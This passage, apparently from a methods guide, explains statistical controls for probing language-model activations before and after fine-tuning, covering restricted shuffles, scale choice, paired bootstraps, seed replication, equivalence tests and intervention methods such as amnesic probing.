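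Repeating the choice of layer in every shuffle makes the p-value valid, but the score on the real labels is still too high. Choosing the layer with the training data alone avoids this. Mishra and colleagues tried a version of this method, choosing each model's layer from its textbook score and using that layer for all four styles. The average drop from textbook to the other styles grew from 0.095 to 0.160, so choosing a separate layer on each style's test set had raised the scores for those styles by about 0.065. Part of that increase was probably luck, but probes may also transfer to a new style better from some layers than from others.

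### Shuffles that keep a known structure

An ordinary shuffle destroys every relation between the labels and the texts, including those that researchers already know about and want to discount. A restricted shuffle reassigns labels only among texts with the same value of a nuisance feature, so the feature predicts the shuffled labels exactly as well as it predicted the real ones. The null hypothesis is then that labels and activations are independent given the nuisance feature.

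In the earlier invented dataset, 70% of informal requests and 30% of formal ones were harmful. If researchers shuffle the harmfulness labels separately within each group, a probe that detects formality perfectly can still reach an AUROC of 0.70 on the shuffled labels. The baseline for the base model's score of 0.78 is therefore about 0.70 instead of 0.50.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used a restricted shuffle to control for a token's position in a text. They studied chains of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. For each token of a chain, they copied the activation into a second run in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether it answered correctly. They used probes to predict this outcome from the activation. Earlier tokens help more often than later ones, so a probe might succeed just by detecting how far along the chain a token was.

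The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among tokens at the same position in different chains. They also ran a control in the style of Hewitt and Liang, which assigned one fixed random label to each position. The table shows the average AUROC over 25 tasks at the layers they used for their main results.

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One fixed random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
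| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The scores in the last row are above 0.5 because position still changes the odds of success. The fixed labels are easier to predict because position determines them completely. In both cases, position explains only a small part of the real probes' success.

The real score was higher than the within-position score for all 50 combinations of model and task, but some of the differences could be noise. For Qwen on questions about causes, the real AUROC was 0.524 and the shuffled AUROC was 0.482, a gap smaller than the real score's standard deviation across folds (0.053). A p-value from many shuffles would show which of the small differences are more than noise. Computing it would require choosing the penalty again for every shuffle, whereas Mehrafarin and Konstas reused the penalty chosen for the real labels. The shuffles would also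 have to allow for the similarity of neighbouring tokens in a chain, because shuffling each position separately gives neighbours unrelated labels, which makes the shuffled scores vary too little. Moving whole series of labels between chains, as *Refit the Probe* did with sequences of symbols, would keep neighbouring labels together, but it is awkward when chains differ in length.

Paired data allow a simpler restricted shuffle. In the medical study, researchers could toss a coin for each question to decide whether to swap the labels of its right and wrong answers. Every question would still have one answer with each label, so its topic could not help a probe predict either the real or the shuffled labels.

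Restricted shuffles work only for features that researchers have labelled, and only if the label varies among texts that have the same value of that feature. If all the benchmark prompts are evaluations and all the free-text prompts are ordinary use, shuffling within each layout reproduces the real dataset every time, so p is 1 however good the probe is. For a feature that takes many values, such as length, researchers can shuffle within narrow bins.

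A before-and-after comparison requires running a restricted baseline separately on each model, because fine-tuning can raise its score, while an ordinary shuffled score stays near 0.5 either way. If the baseline that preserves formality rose from 0.62 in the base model to 0.70 in the fine-tuned one, formality would have become easier for the probe to detect, which could explain some of the 0.08 gain on harmfulness.

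## Analysing a full comparison with numbers

Shuffled labels give scores near chance on both models, so evidence for a specific gain must come from the real scores and their uncertainty. In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations about harmful requests, and researchers test probes for harmfulness and the three control properties on the same 1,000 new requests. Each property has 500 requests labelled "yes" and 500 labelled "no", so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. A request counts as complex if its tree depth is above the median.

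| Property | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness (target) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 15 | 0.92 |
| Formality | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Complexity | 0.79 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Verb tense | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Mean of the controls | | | 1 | 0.07 |
| Excess gain | | | 14 | 0.85 |

The fourth column is in percentage points. The last column uses the log-odds of a correct answer, ln[S / (1 − S)], where S is the accuracy. For harmfulness, the base model's probe is right 710 times and wrong 290 times, so the odds are 2.45 and the log-odds are 0.90. For the fine-tuned model, the odds are 6.14 and the log-odds are 1.82. A one-point gain in accuracy raises the log-odds more when accuracy is already high, because it removes a larger share of the remaining errors.

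Both scales lead to the same conclusion here: harmfulness gained far more than the controls.

### When the scale decides

Suppose harmfulness had risen only from 0.71 to 0.80, and tense, the only control in this case, from 0.95 to 0.97. Harmfulness gained more in points (9 against 2), but tense gained more in log-odds (0.53 against 0.49). Tense also had the larger percentage drop in errors, 40% (from 50 to 30) against 31% for harmfulness (from 290 to 200).

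Log-odds is only one reasonable alternative to raw accuracy. Another is the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. This equals 2Φ⁻¹(S), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, if the probe's outputs for each class are normally distributed with the same spread and the cut-off lies midway between their means. By this measure, harmfulness gained 0.58 and tense 0.47, so the target again improved more.

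Economists have the same problem when they compare changes in two groups. According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), if two groups would have changed by equal amounts in ordinary units, they generally would not have done so in logarithms, and vice versa. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that the assumption of equal changes holds on every increasing scale only if a similar condition holds for the whole distribution of outcomes, not just the average. No theory of fine-tuning predicts whether a general improvement should add equal points or equal log-odds to every property.

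If the target and the control start from the same base score, whichever ends higher has gained more on any increasing scale, so the choice of scale does not affect the direction of the result. This is a good reason to adjust the difficulty of the controls before the comparison so that the base scores match. When the base scores differ, researchers should report gains in both points and log-odds, and treat a conclusion that holds on only one scale as unsettled.

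The reversal in log-odds could also easily be due to chance. Tense gained 20 correct answers, and an approximate 95% interval for its log-odds gain runs from 0.07 to 0.99. Allowing for differences between training runs would widen that interval.

### Ceiling effects and how to avoid them

A tense probe with an accuracy of 0.95 on 1,000 test examples has only 50 errors left to correct, and better activations may not fix any of them. If 5% of the tense labels are wrong at random, even a probe that always detects the true tense will score about 0.95. A flat score would then be very weak evidence that fine-tuning did not improve how the model represents tense.

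Changing the scale cannot restore the missing information, because people with identical answers get identical scores on any scale. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated an exam that became too easy for the people taking it. When a quarter of them answered everything correctly, two scoring scales ranked the top fifth equally badly, with rank correlations of about 0.28, compared with about 0.54 when the exam was harder for them.

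Scores can also reach a ceiling well below 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) therefore treats a benchmark as saturated when the differences between the best models are no larger than the measurement error, whatever their absolute scores.

The most direct remedy is to use harder control items. Selecting only those that the base model's probe got wrong would produce a false gain on the control, because some of those errors are due to chance and a new probe would correct part of them even if the model had not changed. Choosing items by a feature of the text, such as the number of verbs in a conflicting tense, avoids this problem.

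Another remedy is to train every probe on fewer examples, such as 100 instead of 1,000. This lowers the scores and shows whether a probe needs less data to learn the property after fine-tuning. Averaging over many random training samples helps, because small samples make the scores noisier.

### Measuring fragility when accuracy is flat

A third option is to replace accuracy with a measure that can still change. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) proposes measuring how much random noise a probe can tolerate. The method trains a probe on ordinary activations, then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the test activations, trying σ = 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. The critical noise is the lowest of these levels at which accuracy falls below 0.6, and a low value means the representation is fragile.

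The arithmetic is simple for a linear probe. Let mᵢ be the distance of text i from the probe's decision boundary, counted as negative if the text is on the wrong side. The expected accuracy over n texts is then

A(σ) = (1/n) Σ Φ(mᵢ / σ).

Suppose that 95% of texts lie at a distance m on the right side of the probe's decision boundary and 5% lie at the same distance on the wrong side. Accuracy without noise is 0.95 for any m, but it falls to 0.6 when σ reaches about 3.5m, the critical noise. If fine-tuning increased m from 1.0 to 1.5, accuracy without noise would not change, while the critical noise would rise from about 3.5 to 5.3.

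Reblitz-Richardson tested the measure by fine-tuning an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B on three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Darwin. Probes that separated moral from neutral sentences reached almost the same peak accuracy in all three models (0.740, 0.750 and 0.750). Mean critical noise across layers was 7.38 for the fables, 5.63 for the moral statements and 6.94 for Darwin, so the model trained on moral statements seemed to have the most fragile representation.

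Part of that difference arose because the activations were about 10% smaller in the model trained on statements, which made the same noise relatively larger. Reblitz-Richardson therefore rescaled the activations and calculated the critical noise exactly instead of trying five levels. The model trained on statements was still the most fragile, with a critical noise of 1.37 compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two, but rescaling had removed about two thirds of the gap. The 95% interval for its difference from the fables model ran from 0.01 to 0.91, so the evidence is weak, and fine-tuning with a different random seed might have changed the result.

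Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaling for comparisons between layers and raw noise for comparisons within one layer. But this experiment shows that two fine-tuned models can differ in scale at the same layer, so a comparison of base and fine-tuned models should use rescaled activations too.

Critical noise also depends on the starting accuracy, since a probe that scores barely above 0.6 can tolerate hardly any noise. This makes critical noise poorly suited to comparing harmfulness at 0.71 with tense at 0.95. It is more useful for checking whether the model's encoding of tense changed while the probe's accuracy stayed flat.

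### Uncertainty from the choice of texts

Formality gained one point in the main example. If the two scores came from separate samples of 1,000 texts, the 95% interval for the gain would be

0.01 ± 1.96 √(0.88 × 0.12 / 1,000 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000),

or about −1.8 to 3.8 points. The data would be compatible with a small loss and also with a gain a quarter as large as the target's.

Both models processed the same requests, however, so researchers can compare them text by text. Suppose that only the fine-tuned model's probe was right on 40 requests and only the base model's probe on 30. The remaining 930 requests, on which both were right or both wrong, do not affect the gain. Its standard error is

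√(40 + 30 − 10² / 1,000) / 1,000,

or 0.84 points, and the interval narrows to −0.6 to 2.6.

A paired test requires a record of which texts each probe got right. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, kept the results for each of its 5,000 test items but did not link them across conditions, so it could only compare averages from three runs. Linking them would have allowed a paired test without any more model calls. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired comparisons that takes a table of individual items as input.

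The excess gain combines eight accuracies, and a paired bootstrap is the easiest way to find its uncertainty:

1. Draw 1,000 requests at random from the original 1,000, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each drawn request, keep the results of all four probes on both models.
3. Recalculate the eight accuracies and the excess gain.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

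The interval for the excess gain of 14 points is about 10.9 to 17.1, using plausible counts for the other properties and assuming that the probes' errors on different properties are unrelated. The bootstrap does not require that assumption, because it keeps each request's results together.

Related texts also have to stay together. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) used 30 questions per topic, each in six paraphrases, to measure changes in behaviour after fine-tuning, and resampled whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

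Harmfulness gained 15 times as many points as formality, but formality's true gain could be zero, which would make the ratio meaningless. Nadaf reports a ratio only when the interval for its denominator excludes zero.

### Fine-tuning runs are the unit of replication

The bootstrap over texts describes only one fine-tuned model. A claim about how a type of training affects models in general requires several training runs with different random seeds, because the seed affects the data order and the starting values of any new weights.

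In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned the same model on the same Greek reasoning data three times, changing only the seed. The resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured from single runs. The usual margin of error for 1,000 questions, about ±3.4 points, does not account for this variation between seeds.

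More test items do not solve the problem. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a paired bootstrap found a significant difference between two runs that differed only in their seed. The test correctly detected a difference between the models, but the training method did not cause it.

The 0.7-point difference between runs of BERT suggests that probe scores may vary less than benchmark scores, but each study needs to measure its own variation. Suppose five runs give excess gains of 14, 11, 16, 12 and 15 points. The mean is 13.6 and the standard deviation is 2.1, which gives a 95% interval of 11.0 to 16.2. With only the first three runs, the interval would be 7.4 to 19.9, because three runs give a poor estimate of how much runs vary.

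Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs needed per training method:

n ≈ 2 [(1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ]²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference to detect. It gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. For their own study, it came to about 11 runs for an effect of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2. In the invented example, with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a three-point difference in excess gain between the original training and a comparison fine-tune would take about ten runs of each. This is expensive, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for that reason. A study with one run can still report its result, as long as it limits the claim to that model.

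If all the runs use the same test texts, an interval based on the runs alone leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of texts. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) address this in *The MultiBERTs* with a bootstrap that resamples runs and test items together. They trained 25 versions of BERT from different seeds and compared two ways of reducing gender bias. Resampling only the runs gave an apparently strong p-value of 0.005 and resampling only the test items gave 0.053, but resampling both gave an inconclusive 0.132.

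Most probing studies start from a single published base model, so researchers can resample the fine-tuning runs and the texts but not the base model. The conclusions therefore apply only to fine-tuning that model.

### Correcting for many layers

Researchers need to correct for the number of layers they tested if they make claims about every layer, but not if they chose a single layer before the test.

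The Holm method adjusts p-values for the number of layers tested. With 32 layers, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/32, or 0.0016, the next below 0.05/31, and so on until one fails. This is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers give similar results. A bootstrap can account for that similarity. In each resample, researchers calculate how many standard errors each layer's excess gain is from its original value, and record the largest distance. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 in the intervals for all layers. It would be about 3.2 for 32 unrelated layers, and is lower for similar ones. Even at 3.2, the interval for an excess gain of 14 points would be about 9 to 19.

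Claims about which layer is best are less reliable than claims about the size of a score. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reanalysed published probes for evaluation awareness. Resampling the test items moved the best layer across 26% of the model's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst. If several layers score almost equally well, small changes in the data determine which ranks first. Plotting the gain at every layer is therefore more informative than reporting only which layer is best.

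### "No significant change" is not "no change"

The interval for formality's gain, −0.6 to 2.6 points, includes zero, so the gain is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that formality stayed the same.

To show that a change is negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose a margin δ, the smallest change that would matter, and run two tests. One checks whether they can rule out a loss of δ or more, and the other checks the same for a gain. Both tests must succeed at the 5% level, which happens when the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −δ and δ. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof, because researchers must demonstrate equivalence instead of assuming it.

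With a margin of two points, the three controls give three different results:

- **Tense** has a 90% interval of −0.9 to 0.9, so any change was negligible.
- **Formality** has an interval of −0.4 to 2.4. The data establish neither a change nor its absence.
- **Complexity** has an interval of 0.5 to 3.5. It rose significantly, and the rise may be large enough to matter.

The result for tense is weaker than it looks because tense was already near its ceiling. Few of its answers could change, which makes an equivalence test easy to pass.

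The margin can decide the outcome, so researchers should explain why they chose it. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared ten pairs of model designs and found five pairs equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in the training loss, but all ten at 0.03. The translation study used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagreed by more than that. For a control property, a sensible margin is the smallest general gain that would change the conclusion about the target.

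A change can also be statistically significant but negligible. *NOLLI* (2026) compared how well 12 language models solved puzzles in English and in Korean. The difference was significant for four of them in paired tests, but all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of ten points.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) applied a two-point margin to a set of 1,037 exam questions, but not to an official 77-question test, which was too small. In the invented example, even if the true gain in formality were zero, a study would need about 1,500 texts with a paired comparison, or 4,500 without one, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within two points.

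With enough data, a null result can be very informative. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight language models whether someone had altered their internal computation. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the AUROC of the models' answers was 0.5007, and an equivalence test limited any advantage over guessing to less than 0.15 percentage points. This is much stronger evidence of little or no advantage than a non-significant difference would be.

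Researchers who only want to show a specific gain don't need every control to pass an equivalence test. The excess gain already subtracts the controls' gains, and its interval includes the uncertainty in those gains. Equivalence tests are necessary when researchers claim that fine-tuning had no general effect.

### A model results table

The following table shows the invented example in full. It adds a text-only baseline and a comparison fine-tune on an equal number of cooking conversations. Brackets contain paired 95% intervals.

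| Property | Text-only accuracy | Base | Fine-tuned | Gain in points | Gain after comparison fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 15.0 (12.0 to 18.0) | 3.0 (0.6 to 5.4) |
| Formality | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.0 (−0.6 to 2.6) | 1.0 (−0.5 to 2.5) |
| Complexity | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 2.0 (0.3 to 3.7) | 1.0 (−0.6 to 2.6) |
| Verb tense | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0 (−1.1 to 1.1) | 0.0 (−1.1 to 1.1) |
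| Mean of the controls | | | | 1.0 (0.1 to 1.9) | 0.7 (−0.2 to 1.5) |
| Excess gain | | | | 14.0 (10.9 to 17.1) | 2.3 (−0.2 to 4.9) |

The note under such a table should state that the intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of texts for one training run. It should give the result across runs separately (here 13.6 points over five runs, with an interval of 11.0 to 16.2) and name the layer, pooling method, number of training texts and type of probe.

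Small technical details belong in the methods section. Noël built 12 versions of one published probing method, all consistent with its written description. They differed in, for example, which layers counted towards the maximum and whether long prompts were cut off. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the scores, more than any other single factor, including the model.

### A checklist for reviewers

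Barez and colleagues list six standards for probing studies, among them random-label controls, simple probes, results for all layers and checks across seeds and data splits. Their list does not include a comparison with unrelated properties, so a reviewer of a before-and-after study needs some further questions:

- Did the researchers choose the target, controls, layer, metric and equivalence margin before they saw the fine-tuned model's scores?
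- Are the controls unrelated to the target in both the fine-tuning data and the probing data?
- Did both models process identical texts, with the same probe, pooling method and number of training examples?
- Do the results show each control's gain, or only the average? Kaplan found that a single overall score hid changes in particular traits.
- Could every control have risen, given its base score and the errors in its labels?
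- Is the target's own gain clearly above zero, as well as the excess gain?
- Does the conclusion hold in both points and log-odds?
- What do the error bars measure? A conference checklist reproduced in *Beyond Pairs* (2026) asks authors to name the source of variation, such as the data split or the random initialisation, and to explain the calculation.
- How many fine-tuning runs are there, and does the claim go beyond those models?
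- If the study says that the controls did not change, how large a change could it have missed?
- Did the researchers publish the result for every text, so that others can repeat the paired analysis?

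## Deciding what a specific gain says about the model

Suppose a study passes every item on that checklist. Harmfulness gained 15 points, the excess gain is 14, and neither surface cues nor chance explains it. Then this kind of probe can now detect harmfulness more easily at this layer, and the controls did not improve as much. This doesn't establish that the model uses the information, because researchers train the probe to detect harmfulness, and the model's later layers may not use what it detects.

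A specific gain also doesn't show that the improved representation caused a change in the model's behaviour. The fine-tuned model may refuse more harmful requests because it represents harmfulness more clearly, or training may have separately improved that representation and made the model more likely to refuse any request.

### Models can encode tense without needing it

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* tested whether models still encode a property that is useless for their training task. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help the models answer. The researchers trained comparison models on equally many pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both groups for tense using SentEval sentences,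 where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

They ran the experiment with pretrained word vectors and again with random ones. The table shows the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Pretrained vectors, mixed tenses | Pretrained vectors, past only | Random vectors, mixed tenses | Random vectors, past only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| Recurrent network, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
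| Recurrent network, maximum | 81.1 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| Recurrent network, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |

Making tense useless lowered accuracy by at most two points, while starting from random word vectors lowered it by 16 to 21, so most of the score came from the earlier training of the word vectors. A before-and-after comparison removes this contribution by subtracting the base model's score. The 11 to 14 points above chance that remained with random vectors are weaker evidence that the task itself taught tense. An untrained network might do as well, because even random vectors identify words, and a sentence's other verbs usually share the main verb's tense.

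A more direct demonstration used an artificial task in which models judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The models solved the task perfectly without needing the "c", yet a classifier trained on their internal states could detect its presence with 90% accuracy.

These results mostly support using tense as a control, because the tense score hardly depended on whether tense could help with the task. But the models were small and predate current architectures, and the study did not test training that specifically rewards attention to tense. The results also mean that a rise in the tense score is not evidence that the model has started to rely on tense, and the same caution applies to the target property's score.

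### Probe scores and performance across 32 models

If probe scores indicated what models can do, models that score higher on grammar probes should also do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* with 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover the grammatical links between words from the models' activations. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability.

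None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. When the most established probe recovered ten percentage points more of the links, the model's BLiMP score was on average 1.3 points higher (p = 0.12). With only 32 models, these figures imply a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 3 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

Comparisons within each model were also discouraging. For four difficult test sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the link most relevant to the answer, such as the one between a subject and its verb. For most models, in three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only about 40% to 60% of sentences.

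The study also included a control probe unrelated to sentence structure, which predicted the distance between the context-free GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. Its score still significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms. Two of the syntax probes predicted performance in only one of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, matching words like "herself" to the right noun. Adding the control probe to the analysis did not weaken that result, but Agarwal and colleagues treat it as probably spurious because an unrelated probe could also predict one area.

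Researchers with several fine-tuning runs could use control properties in the same way. If models from runs with larger harmfulness gains also refuse more harmful requests, researchers could check whether gains in formality predict refusals equally well.

### Removing or changing a property

Intervention tests offer more direct evidence of use. Let u be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. Researchers can remove an activation's component along that direction,

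h′ = h − (u · h)u,

or push the activation along it,

h′ = h + au,

where a sets the strength. The model then continues its computation from h′, and the researchers compare its output with the original.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linguistic properties from BERT just before it predicted words. They trained a probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until new probes did no better than choosing the most common class. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always choosing the most common class, but removing this information barely changed word prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Removing broad parts of speech, which a probe detected with 92% accuracy, lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across the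 six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removing the property lowered word prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

### Why researchers need to refit the probe

Many studies remove only the single direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* shows that this rarely removes the property. Its main experiments used small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. After one direction was removed, a new probe trained on the altered activations had accuracy within two points of the original probe's in 58 of 60 cases.

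Suppose an activation stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. If the model's later layers use the first number, its performance drops sharply even though the activation still contains y. If they use the second, performance doesn't change even though the model needs y. A large drop therefore shows that the model is sensitive to the removed direction, but the model may still need the property if the drop is small.

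Refitting the probe reveals the problem, and removing more directions can solve it. On two of the tasks, removing one direction had reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. Removal then continued until new probes fell to chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. In nine of ten combinations of task and model type, this eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 4%. In those nine cases, the models needed information that had seemed unused when only one direction was removed.

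However, removing so many directions can destroy unrelated information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT study with 45 detailed part-of-speech tags. The original method removed 765 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 14.6%. Removing 765 random directions instead cut it to 4.9%, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of part-of-speech information in particular.

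Mean projection, which removes the differences between the classes' average activations, needed only 45 directions. Word prediction fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing random directions. A refitted probe's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 16.7%, close to the 13.2% from always choosing the most common tag. In the two-number example, the two classes' average activations differ in both numbers, so removing that difference erases both copies, which may explain why mean projection works better. LEACE, a related method with a mathematical guarantee, gave similar results. All these methods target information that a linear probe can read, so a model could still use the property in a non-linear form.

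### Good probes can make poor interventions

The best direction for reading a property is often not the best for changing it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. They then swapped the component along the probe's direction between two people's activations and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the other person's. A regression without a penalty on large weights predicted birth years best, with a squared error of 0.07 against 0.25 with the penalty. But swapping along the unpenalised probe's direction had no more effect than leaving the model alone, while swapping along the penalised probe's direction cut the error in the predicted decade by almost half.

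The formula for the weights explains the difference. Along each principal component (one of a set of uncorrelated directions that together describe the activations), the probe's weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the penalty and n the number of texts. Without a penalty, a direction in which activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a small chance correlation. Emneby and colleagues measured prediction error on the same texts they used for training, which flatters the unpenalised probe. They also chose the penalty that worked best for the swap, which flatters the penalised one.

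*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compared reading and steering in three instruction-tuned models, holding the side effect on neutral text fixed. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering lay closer to the difference between the class averages than the best direction for reading did. A failed intervention along the probe's own direction is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the property.

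A probe's direction can mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into separately learned features. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily but that did not strongly affect the model's output changed 6% of its true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that also strongly affected the output changed up to 27%, compared with 1% for random features. Some of this difference is expected, because Tiwari and colleagues selected the second group partly for its estimated influence on the answer.

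### Control properties in intervention tests

If removing harmfulness also removes formality, either removal could explain a change in refusals. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how fully an intervention changes the target property (completeness) and how far it leaves other properties intact (selectivity, which here does not involve random labels). It scores both from 0 to 1, using probes trained on separate, balanced data.

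One experiment altered whether BERT's final layer represented the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, using the number of another noun as the control. The best method scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. The repeated removal that Elazar and colleagues used scored 0.33 and 0.78, and one non-linear method scored 0.89 and 0.40.

Formality, complexity and verb tense can serve as controls in the same way, but they need a different check from the target. For the target, researchers should refit the probe to show that no readable information is left. For the controls, they should also apply the original probes without refitting, because the model's later layers stay fixed too and may be unable to use information that has merely moved to another direction. Comparing the probes' predicted probabilities, as Canby and colleagues do, can reveal damage before it affects accuracy.

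The following invented results are for the fine-tuned model from the full comparison.

| Measure | No intervention | Harmfulness removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness accuracy, refitted probe | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Formality accuracy, original probe | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Complexity accuracy, original probe | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Verb tense accuracy, original probe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
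| Harmful requests refused | 88% | 41% | 87% |

This would be good evidence that refusals depend on the removed information. If formality had fallen to 0.70, the explanation would be much less clear.

Researchers can also intervene on verb tense. When Klerings and colleagues steered Llama and Qwen towards a chosen tense in freely generated sentences, 94% and 96% of the outputs were well formed and in that tense. They also checked whether the verb's aspect stayed the same, and found that poorly tuned steering could change the topic or produce broken text. Whether a model uses a property depends on the task, since tense directions can affect what current models write, while the older models in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* encoded tense even when their task gave them no use for it.

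Interventions can also be too powerful. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared probe directions with directions optimised to change a model's output. In the largest model tested, the optimised directions had nearly three times the effect on the log-odds of the intended word (9.95 compared with 3.42). But they could also make the model give arbitrary answers, such as "dog" in place of "he". After the effect on such arbitrary tasks was subtracted, the probe directions scored higher, at 3.79 compared with 2.48.

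### Did the gain change the behaviour?

Intervening on the fine-tuned model alone cannot show what fine-tuning changed. Suppose removing information about harmfulness lowers the fine-tuned model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 88% to 41%, and the base model's from 60% to 13%. The fine-tuned model's rate is 28 points higher both with and without the information, which suggests that fine-tuning made it more likely to refuse in general. If the removal lowered the base model's rate only from 60% to 55%, fine-tuning would seem to have made refusals depend much more on that information.

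Even then, the gain in readability may not explain the refusals, because fine-tuning could have taught the later layers to use information that the base model already represented well enough. Researchers can test this by copying the base model's activations at the probed layer into the fine-tuned model, much as Laubrock copied states between training stages. If the fine-tuned model still refuses 88% of harmful requests, it did not need the clearer representation at that layer. If refusals fall, something in the replaced activations was responsible, but not necessarily the representation of harmfulness, because copying replaces every other property too.
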